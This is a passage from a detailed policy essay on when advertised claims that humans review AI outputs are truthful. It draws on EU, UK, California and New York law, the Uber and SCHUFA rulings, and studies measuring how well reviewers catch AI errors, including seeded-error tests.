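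The Act mainly changed enforcement. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used to need a court order to stop a misleading practice. It can now decide itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A start-up with a turnover of £2 million could therefore be fined 15% of its turnover. The company can appeal to a court. In November 2025 the CMA opened its first cases under these powers, against eight companies, over hidden fees and pressure selling. None concerned AI or human review.

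Consumers who subscribed because of a misleading action may themselves be able to cancel the contract or claim a discount or damages, but this right does not cover misleading omissions. A patient would therefore have a better claim over the words "a nurse checks every summary" than over the vendor's failure to disclose that contract staff read the records.

The advertising code is stricter about evidence than the Directive. The Committee of Advertising Practice writes the code, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), an industry-funded body, applies it to most non-broadcast advertising, including companies' own websites. Before an advertisement appears, the advertiser must hold documentary evidence for any claim that readers are likely to regard as objective and that evidence could prove. If the evidence is inadequate, the ASA may treat the claim as misleading. The vendor that pieced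 together its March reviews from the nurses' emails might satisfy a court under Article 12, but it would have broken this rule by publishing the slogan before it had assembled the evidence.

The code also protects readers who see an advertisement in the course of business, so the hospital could complain to the ASA about the summary program. The ASA cannot impose fines, but it can publish its ruling and tell the vendor to withdraw the claim. If the vendor refuses, the ASA can refer it to trading standards officers, who can take it to court.

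## When the law treats human involvement as real

A regulator that demands evidence for the claim "reviewed by a human" must first decide what counts as a review, which advertising law doesn't define. Laws on automated decisions come closer to a definition. They protect people when software alone makes an important decision about them, such as whether they get a loan or keep a job, so courts and regulators have had to work out when a person's involvement in a decision is real.

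These laws also give companies a reason to exaggerate human involvement, because those that can show it was meaningful usually avoid the duties that come with automation. The AI Act's exemption for minor tasks has a similar effect.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented.

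Europe's data protection regulators do not read "solely" in Article 22 literally, which would let a company avoid the article by paying somebody to click "confirm". Under their guidelines, revised in 2018, a company cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the software's results without influencing them, the decision is still solely automated. For the involvement to be more than a token gesture, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

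The guidelines do not bind courts, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) describes court precedents as scarce. The most useful precedent for claims of human oversight concerns Uber.

### What Uber said its staff did

Four drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's privacy notice at the time listed deactivating fraudulent users as an example of automated decision-making, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. In court, however, Uber argued that people had made the decisions. Software flagged possible fraud using dozens of rules, and a risk team then investigated under protocols that required them to look at facts beyond the software's output. Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

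In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this description as proof of "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the claim, as De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the result for three of the four drivers. It wanted evidence of what the employees had actually contributed, and several things were missing:

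- Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions about these three drivers.
- The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted them or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, indicates that Uber also gave no examples or numbers of cases in which staff had spoken to a driver before deciding.
- Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. They worked at an office in Krakow, according to the trade publication TaxiPoint.

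The court concluded that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Turner (2023), a barrister who represented the drivers, stresses that the ruling rejected Uber's reliance on humans in the loop. But the court found only that Uber had failed to show that the Krakow team's work mattered, not that the team never opened a file. A consumer authority using Article 12 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive could reason similarly about a vendor that has a review team but no records.

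The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court thought the interview made real human intervention plausible enough. That is a fairly low bar, since an interview shows that somebody listened to the driver but not that they judged the evidence well.

The Dutch court also held that the GDPR's right to an explanation of an automated decision applies only if the decision is fully automated. Under this reading, a company that proves its human reviewers are real does not owe the driver that explanation. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the judgments, objects that software can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes, and prefers the wider reading that Austria's regulator adopted in 2020. Uber did owe the three successful drivers an explanation, and it later incurred a €584,000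 penalty for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers for low ratings. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that Uber has stopped the practices and appealed.

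Uber's public response is a claim of human oversight. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company's policies include human reviews. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, Uber adds that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. The regulator disputes the claim about permanent deactivations. Even on Uber's account, software alone could stop a driver from earning for a while, so the statement about human reviews would be true but would omit when those reviews happen.

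### SCHUFA and the score that decides

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about a company that left the human decision to its customers. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a debt. An applicant rejected by a lender asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained only its general method, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it merely supplied information while lenders made the decisions.

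The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. On those facts, the Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22, if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in legal protection, because the lender would be treated as the only decision-maker even though only the agency knew how the score worked.

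SCHUFA is a problem for vendors who advertise that their customers' staff stay in control. Suppose a vendor sells employers a program that scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and states on its website that "recruiters make every hiring decision". If recruiters reject nearly everyone who scores below 40, an applicant could argue that the vendor's score was the decision. The ruling concerned credit, and a court might treat hiring differently, but the reasoning does not depend on the decision being financial.

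The test also depends on how people behave rather than on their job descriptions. One indication of how strongly lenders draw on a score is their override rate, the share of outputs they examine and then change or reject. Lenders may have a low rate because the score is accurate rather than because they are careless, but under SCHUFA the score could still count as the decision.

### The UK: every decision, before it takes effect

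The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Companies can now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

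The new Article 22A puts the old guidance into law. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The government can also make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explained the phrase in draft guidance in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

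- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer must do this for every decision before the company applies it to the person, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement. The company should also keep a record of how the human was involved. By these standards, a doctor who reads 2% of outputs, a week late, is not meaningfully involved in any of them. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reported in August that the ICO was still preparing a formal code of practice.

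The ICO found that most employers it looked at in recruitment thought their software only supported decisions, and required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores and select people by hand. But the evidence suggested that managers often barely looked at the low scorers. In a case study from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been taught to review everyone but concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a manager clicked the button.

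The same hiring process can therefore include meaningful human involvement for a successful candidate and none for a rejected one. If an employer advertised that "a hiring manager reviews every application", the claim would be true only for the successful applicants, who need that assurance least. The ICO has also told developers of recruitment tools to review their marketing claims about human involvement, which brings data protection guidance very close to advertising law.

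The draft is more lenient in places. In one of its examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness. An HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning, and the ICO accepts this as meaningful human involvement. But if the clock was wrong, a manager who looked only at its data would probably never find out.

### California: whether the reviewer can interpret, analyse and change

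The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) has issued rules on automated decision-making technology. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. From then on, they must give consumers notice, access to information about the decision and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out.

The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. As the National Law Review sets out the test, a person counts as involved only if they:

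1. know how to interpret and use the output
2. review and analyse it, together with any other information relevant to the decision
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

According to another commentary in the National Law Review, the reviewers will probably be fairly senior, since junior staff seldom have the authority to overturn a result. That would make real review expensive and token review more tempting.

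An earlier draft, CPPA (2024), was broader because it covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision. It would have covered a bank even if an officer thought hard about a credit score that nearly always prevailed. The final rule does not cover the bank if the officer meets the three conditions. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes the change as bringing California closer to the European focus on full automation. In one respect, the change moved California further from European law, because the abandoned wording resembled SCHUFA's "draws strongly".

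California and the UK both expect the reviewer to understand the output and be able to depart from it. California puts more weight on reviewing other relevant information, which would help with the faulty clock. The ICO's draft guidance is more explicit about timing, spot checks and record-keeping, but California's three conditions are in the regulation itself.

### New York City: employers judge their own involvement

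New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The city's rules limit that phrase to three situations:

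- The employer relies on the score alone.
- The employer gives the score more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the score to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

The law applies if an employer gives 40% weight to the software's score and 30% each to the CV and the interview, but not if it weights all three equally. Few hiring managers decide by percentages, so an employer can often describe its process in a way that keeps it outside the law. No rule requires it to publish that description or explain why it considers itself exempt.

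Compliance seems to have been low, though it is hard to say how low. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers might have been breaking the law, not using such tools, or using them with enough human judgment to be exempt, and an outsider could not tell which. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The city had also relied largely on complaints, and received only two in about two years. That isn't surprising, since a rejected applicant rarely knows that a score existed, let alone how much weight it had.

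### The tests against the five questions

The rules on automated decisions answer some of a buyer's five questions about human review much better than others.

| Test | Who? | What share? | When? | What power? | What result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and the EU guidelines | Someone competent | Each significant decision | Before the decision | Authority to change it | Actual influence, but no measure of errors caught |
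| SCHUFA | Not specified | Not specified | Before the customer acts on the score | Not specified | How strongly customers follow the score |
| UK law and draft ICO guidance | Someone trained and qualified | Every decision; spot checks fail | Before the company applies the decision | Discretion and authority to alter it | A record of involvement, but no measure of errors caught |
| California | Someone who can interpret the output | Each significant decision | While making the decision | Authority to make or change it | None |
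| New York City | Not specified | Not specified | While making the decision | The score must not dominate or overrule other factors | None for the reviewer; the bias audit tests the software |

Most of the tests concern competence and authority, as does most of Article 14 of the AI Act, which lists what overseers must be able to do. None of them sets a minimum time for a review, although too little time is probably the most common reason a qualified reviewer stops reading.

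None requires a company to prove that its reviewers catch errors either. The ICO came closest in 2019, when it suggested that companies' monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). This is a sensible warning sign, but a careful reviewer would also agree most of the time with a system that seldom errs.

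The gap exists because these laws are partly meant to give people a human who will listen to them and take responsibility, which has some value even if the human is no more accurate than the software. A buyer of an AI contract-review service, by contrast, mostly wants the service to find mistakes.

### Whether advertising regulators should borrow the tests

Suppose the vendor of the hiring program advertises that "a human reviews every rejection", but its staff click "confirm" on 600 rejections an hour. An advertising regulator could use the privacy tests to argue that this isn't review. The vendor could hardly claim to be surprised, because European regulators have said since 2018 that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. Under the FTC's reasonable basis theory, the tests might also help show what evidence experts in the field consider reasonable, a factor on which there is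 otherwise little guidance.

Borrowing would also catch companies that describe the same process in two ways. To avoid the rules on automation, a bank might tell a privacy regulator that its officers genuinely decide each loan. It could not then easily tell an advertising regulator that "reviewed by our loan officers" was just a loose phrase. The same goes for an employer that escapes the New York law by stressing its managers' judgment while its software vendor advertises "fully automated screening".

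The main objection to applying data protection tests to advertising claims is that Article 22 concerns whether a person needs protection from a machine, while advertising law concerns what a reader took a sentence to mean. Consumers have not read the guidelines, and some would take "reviewed by experts" to mean that experts look at a sample. A vendor that reviews a sample and explains this clearly has deceived nobody, though it would fail the ICO's test. The legal thresholds also reflect political compromise, so they can change without any change in how consumers understand "human review", as happened when California dropped "key factor" from its draft.

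Many advertised products fall outside these laws because they don't make significant decisions about people. A program that edits a builder's contract or summarises a medical record, for example, only produces a document. Some of the laws' tests for human involvement still fit such products, since a nurse who can rewrite a summary has authority over it, but nobody drafted the tests for them.

A less obvious danger of borrowing these tests is that they would be too easy to pass. A patient who reads "checked by a doctor" probably assumes that the doctor would notice a missing penicillin allergy. But a doctor who has the right training and full authority and opens the record might satisfy the UK's and California's criteria despite missing the allergy every time. If passing the tests protected the vendor from a charge of deception, the patient would be worse off than under the ordinary test,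 based on what the words conveyed.

The tests are therefore more useful for challenging a company's claim than for defending it. If a vendor claims that a person reviews or decides each case, but that person lacks the authority, competence or information to change the result, a regulator has good grounds to call the claim misleading without commissioning a survey. A vendor that passes the tests has shown only that its reviewers are in a position to catch errors. If its advertising promises that they do catch them, as "clinically verified" arguably does, the vendor also needs evidence of that, which no data protection authority would have asked it to collect.

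## What evidence could support a claim of human oversight

No regulator appears to have published a standard list of the evidence a company needs before it advertises human oversight. Existing guidance is general. It includes the FTC's six factors for a reasonable basis and the ICO's advice to record how a human was involved. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting who oversees a system, what they monitor and how they can intervene. They call it an initial version and wrote it for people who design oversight, not for advertisers.

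A company can still use the legal tests to decide what evidence to keep on file. The evidence must match the wording of the claim, as the Workado case shows, and it is safest to have it before publishing the claim. No authority has endorsed such a file, so keeping one lowers legal risk but does not guarantee protection.

### Matching the proof to the claim

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would fall short |
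|---|---|---|
| "A human reviews every output" | A log of who opened each output, when, and when the company released it, with a total that matches the number delivered | A staff list with reviewers on it |
| "Experts review our outputs" | The licences and training of the people named in the log | The CVs of an advisory panel |
| "Humans can intervene" | Written authority, and drills that record whether a reviewer stopped a bad output and how long it took | A stop button that nobody has tried |
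| "Human oversight keeps it safe" | A measured fall in harmful errors, compared with the same system without reviewers | Logs, licences and drills alone |
| "Fully automated" | A count of every human intervention, whoever employs the person | A count like Presto's "non-intervention" rate, which left out off-site workers |

Logs and licences can show who the reviewers were and what they did, but not whether their review made anyone safer, so a claim about safety needs a measurement of errors.

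The claim that humans can intervene needs testing because reviewers may be unable to use the authority they have on paper. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege that employees who departed from the software's estimate risked their jobs. The vendor of the summary program could run a drill by putting a dangerously wrong summary in a nurse's queue at a busy hour. If summaries reach the hospital after ten seconds and the nurse needs three minutes to stop one, she can't intervene in time. Records of what happened to reviewers who often disagreed with the software would help show that they were free to do so.

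### Four measurements and how each can mislead

Review coverage is the share of a system's outputs that a person examines. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used software that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note. The physicians formally evaluated the safety of 356 of the 7,545 notes it produced over two months in 2024, or 4.7%. They presumably also read most of the others before signing them, so a vendor could report coverage of 4.7% or close to 100%, depending on what it counted as a review. Coverage also doesn't show whether the person who opened an output checked it carefully.

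A very short review time per case can discredit a claim of oversight. Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds leaves hardly any time for reading. A long time is weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have had the file open while doing something else. Fast reviews can also be careful. In the knee MRI experiment that Bauer cites, clinicians took 14.0 seconds per scan by themselves and 9.4 seconds with AI help, and they were more accurate with the help. An average can also hide skipped cases, since a mean of three minutes could come from spending six minutes on half the summaries and no time on the rest.

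A low override rate, meaning that reviewers seldom change or reject what they examine, may reflect a good system or an inattentive reviewer. Suppose one program makes errors in 2% of its summaries and the nurses reviewing them catch all of them, while another makes errors in 4% and its nurses catch half. Both have an override rate of 2%, but the second program's nurses miss errors in one of every fifty summaries.

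A high override rate can mislead too, since an edit doesn't always correct an error. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to the medical reference service Epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, which would be seven to nine physicians for each error. But 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, so at least a few must have edited a draft and left the mistake in. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

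The detection rate is the share of errors in examined outputs that reviewers catch. It comes closest to what buyers want to know, but it excludes errors in outputs that nobody examined and correct outputs that a reviewer makes worse. A misspelt street name also counts the same as a missing allergy unless the company separates them.

### Why the denominator must be stated

A company can report the same number of oversight failures as a small percentage or a much larger one, depending on the denominator. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. In 12 of the 5,264 AI-assisted observations (0.2%), a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting a wrong answer from the AI. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so this happened in 10% of the observations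 where the AI made an error. A hospital that wants to know whether pathologists catch the AI's errors needs the 10% figure, because it counts only observations in which there was an error to catch.

Override rates can also overstate human review. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs from a New York health system to study how 75 health professionals used AI-drafted replies to patients. They used 19.4% of the drafts overall. The software had also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that received no response. A vendor that counted every unused draft as a rejection could claim that professionals reviewed the drafts very strictly, though perhaps nobody had read the unused ones.

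A company that publishes a percentage should say what it is a percentage of, what period it covers, and who decided what counted as an error.

### How much error is left

Suppose the summary program makes a clinically important error in 4% of its summaries. The vendor's nurses read a random 25% of the summaries before or shortly after delivery, notice 60% of the errors in what they read, and correct 90% of those before a doctor relies on the summary. Among 10,000 summaries, there are 400 errors. The nurses see 100 of these, notice 60 and correct 54 in time. The other 346 reach a doctor uncorrected.

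In general, the remaining error rate is

*e*(1 − *cdf*)

where *e* is the error rate before review, *c* the coverage, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of detected errors that somebody corrects in time. Here it is 4% × (1 − 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.9), or 3.46%. The formula assumes that review is independent of error, meaning that a faulty summary is no more likely than a good one to end up in front of a nurse.

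Many vendors use software to flag doubtful outputs for review instead of choosing them at random. In that case, *c* has to be the share of errors that reviewers see, which may be far above or below the share of outputs they read.

| Arrangement | Share of errors nurses see | Share noticed | Corrected in time | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 25% of summaries | 25% | 60% | 90% | 3.46% |
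| 25% chosen by software that flags errors well | 70% | 60% | 90% | 2.49% |
| 25% chosen by software that overlooks omissions | 10% | 60% | 90% | 3.78% |
| Every summary, with the same care | 100% | 60% | 90% | 1.84% |
| Every summary, in a hurry | 100% | 15% | 90% | 3.46% |
| Random 2%, a week late | 2% | 60% | 0% | 4.00% |

Good flagging reduces the remaining errors by more than a quarter for the same amount of reading, but bad flagging is worse than choosing summaries at random. The vendor can find out which it has by carefully checking a random sample of the summaries the software did not flag.

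Rushed review should concern any vendor that advertises "a human reviews every summary", because the claim can be true without making patients any safer. If the vendor extends review from a 25% sample to every summary without hiring anyone, and the rush cuts detection from 60% to 15%, just as many errors reach doctors as before.

The formula leaves out errors that reviewers introduce. If the nurses spoil 1% of the correct summaries in their random sample, they add 24 errors per 10,000 summaries, and the total rises from 346 to 370. They still correct more errors than they introduce, but the added errors cancel nearly half of the benefit.

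### Seeded-error tests

The detection rate is the hardest of these figures to measure, because nobody has a list of the errors that everybody missed. A seeded-error test gets round this by placing known errors among the items under review. For the summary program it could work like this:

1. Clinicians outside the review team agree on realistic errors, including serious ones, and put them into copies of ordinary summaries.
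2. The vendor adds the copies to the nurses' normal queue, spread over several weeks, without marking them.
3. The nurses work as usual.
4. The vendor counts the errors they caught in time, and withdraws every test summary before it can reach a patient's record.

If the nurses catch all 60 seeded errors, that result doesn't support an advertisement that they catch everything. A team that misses 5% of errors still has a 4.6% chance of catching 60 in a row (0.95<sup>60</sup>), so at 95% confidence, a perfect score rules out only true miss rates above about 5%. Dividing three by the number of seeded errors gives a good approximation of this limit. To support "our nurses catch 99% of errors", the vendor would need about 300 seeded errors without a miss.

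If the nurses catch 36 of the 60, their true detection rate could be from about 47% to 72%. If they read a random 25% of summaries, this uncertainty hardly matters, because the remaining error rate would be between 3.35% and 3.58%. If they read every summary, the range widens to about 1.4% to 2.3%. A vendor whose nurses read few summaries would probably do better to pay for more reading than for a more precise test.

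The statistics also require each error to be caught or missed independently of the others. If three nurses each receive 20 errors, one tired nurse can account for most of the misses, and the real uncertainty is larger than the calculated one.

A more serious problem is that the seeded errors may not resemble the real ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used the same method on 36 people who supervised an AI coding agent. Each person completed six programming tasks. In two of them, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The figure ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so an experimenter who had picked only the easiest or only the hardest defect would have reached a very different conclusion about the same people.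 *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what isn't there. A test made up of wrong doses would therefore be weak evidence of how well reviewers catch missing penicillin allergies, and the vendor should report each type of error separately.

Seeding may also change the detection rate it measures. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task where the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but alertness seems to wear off fast. If regular seeding keeps nurses alert, that is a good reason to do it, though the measured detection rate would then hold only while the seeding continued.

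### What experiments have found

Reviewers are poor judges of how well they review. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study failed to fix 43 silent defects, and they had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of them. All 20 clinicians interviewed after the knee MRI experiment denied that the AI had misled them. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, 75% of the physicians considered the AI drafts safe. A vendor's file should not rely on statements from staff that they check carefully.

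Activity is also an unreliable sign of oversight. People who found the silent defects spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed them, although some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the code. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Software that scores reviewers by clicks and keystrokes could therefore rate people who miss defects above those who find them.

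Training and expertise help, but less than a phrase like "expert-reviewed" implies. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six suggestions for half of the physicians. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians may never have seen the planted errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better without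 it.

*Augmentation or erosion* summarises an older experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers supplied the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the setting was hardly typical. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a similar effect. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked less at the cancers. A nurse who reads a fluent summary that omits a patient's allergy may be in much the same position.

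Better tools do not necessarily produce better review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on checking the work of a web-browsing agent. A redesigned interface helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and when people missed an error they were more confident in the agent than before. Some justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Vendors who sell oversight features should test whether users catch more errors, because users may well like a feature that doesn't help them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise the actions as they happen.

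However, *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition makes cruder mistakes than a language model, and they may be easier to see. But the improvement is large, and a safety claim needs this kind of before-and-after figure.

Most experiments compare people working alone with people using AI, which shows whether the AI helps the people. A company that advertises human oversight is claiming that people improve the AI's results, so the relevant comparison is between people using AI and the AI alone.

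Two experiments provide enough detail for that comparison. In the knee MRI study, each of the 40 clinicians read 200 scans twice, once with AI and once without, in random order and 14 days apart. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease unaided, then saw the answer and sources of an AI system called CORA and could change their answers. They made 736 decisions in all. The AI systems' own error rates below are calculated from the counts in the two studies.

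| | Knee scans | Skin disease questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone: wrong | 12.8% | 29.2% |
| AI alone: wrong | About 9% | 12.5% |
| People with AI: wrong | 3.6% | 17.4% |
| AI errors that people avoided | About two-thirds | About one-third |

The knee study, which Bauer cites as evidence of automation bias, is also an example of successful human oversight. The clinicians made fewer than half as many errors as the AI, resisting most of its mistakes and rarely rejecting its correct answers.

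CORA helped the physicians a good deal on the skin questions, where they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But their review did not make CORA's answers more accurate. They avoided 31 of its 92 errors and gave a wrong answer in 67 cases where it was right, mostly by sticking to their first choice. This experiment would not support an advertisement that called CORA's answers "more accurate thanks to physician review." The result might differ in a clinic, where the physician can examine the patient, or if reviewers saw CORA's draft before committing to an answer.

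Physicians were less likely to resist CORA's errors when its citations seemed to support it. When physicians had first answered correctly and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. A vendor that links each line of a summary to a source should test its nurses with the links switched on.

The contrast between the two studies partly fits Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Wilson and colleagues cite against keeping a human in the loop. The meta-analysis was published before most of today's AI existed. It found that combining people with AI led to performance losses in decision tasks but gains in creative tasks, and that losses tended to occur when the AI was better than the people. The skin study follows that pattern but the knee study doesn't, although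 the AI in the knee study was only slightly better than the average clinician. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises newer medical trials, including one from 2026 in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, though the doctor and the AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone.

A vendor cannot use any of these numbers in place of its own. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that the controlled studies mostly use artificial tasks and proxy measures. Detection rates varied so much between tasks that a vendor who used a rate from a published experiment would repeat Workado's mistake.

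### How much proof is enough

The FTC's six factors and Article 14 of the AI Act already allow requirements to be proportionate. It seems fair for the amount of proof to depend on the possible harm and on how much the claim promises. The company's size should matter less, because a patient summary that omits a penicillin allergy is just as dangerous when it comes from a start-up.

A company that advertises its recipe app with the claim "our cooks try out a few recipes every week" needs a dated list of the recipes and the cooks' names. It would be unreasonable to also require a test of whether the cooks catch planted errors. If the company says the recipes are "checked for allergens", a missed allergen could put someone in hospital, so it should be able to show who checked each recipe and how often the checks miss an allergen.

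To support the claim that "a nurse reads every summary before delivery", a ten-person company selling the summary program needs the log and the nurses' licences, which cost it very little. To say that the nurses make the summaries safer, it should also run a seeded-error test. Sixty errors at three minutes each would take three hours of nursing time, plus perhaps a few days to prepare them. A small vendor cannot wait for real errors to accumulate, because 500 summaries a year with an error rate of 4% would give it only 20. To claim "clinically proven to reduce errors", it would need a proper comparison of reviewed and unreviewed summaries. If that is too expensive, it can make a weaker claim.

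Requiring numbers as evidence of oversight may still favour large companies over honest small ones, but a small company can avoid most of the expense by making a modest claim. For example, it needs only its review log to support "Nurses read a quarter of our summaries", which also gives a hospital more information than "overseen by clinicians" does.

Bauer doubts that outsiders can verify whether oversight works, and argues that a provider can certify it only by promising to pay if it fails. A small vendor could make this promise without running any tests, and the promise would give it a reason to keep its nurses alert. But a start-up might be unable to pay a claim, and under the FTC's rule a promise to pay is not evidence that a nurse read anything.

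Evidence also goes out of date. If a vendor switches to a new AI model, the errors may be rarer and harder to spot, so last year's detection rate may no longer apply. The vendor would need to test its nurses again before repeating the claim. It would also need to retest them if it cut their number or gave them more to read.

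## How a regulator could check the evidence

A company chooses what goes into its file of evidence, so a regulator would want to compare the file with records the company made for other reasons, such as payroll. The cheapest checks need no legal powers. They are worth doing first because they can show that a claim is impossible. If they don't, they help the regulator decide which documents to demand.

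### Counting the reviewers

Suppose a company sells banks an AI system that answers customers' questions. It advertises that "a person reviews every answer" and tells investors that the system delivers 200,000 answers a day. If each review takes 90 seconds, reviewing a day's answers takes 5,000 hours. A reviewer who spends 6.5 hours of a shift reviewing can check 260 answers, so the company needs about 770 reviewers at work every day. If each of them works 225 days a year, it must employ roughly 1,250.

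Suppose the payroll and the contractors' invoices show 60 reviewers at work on a typical day. Together they have 390 hours, enough to spend seven seconds on every answer or 90 seconds on 7.8% of the answers. A bank would not understand the advertisement to mean either level of review.

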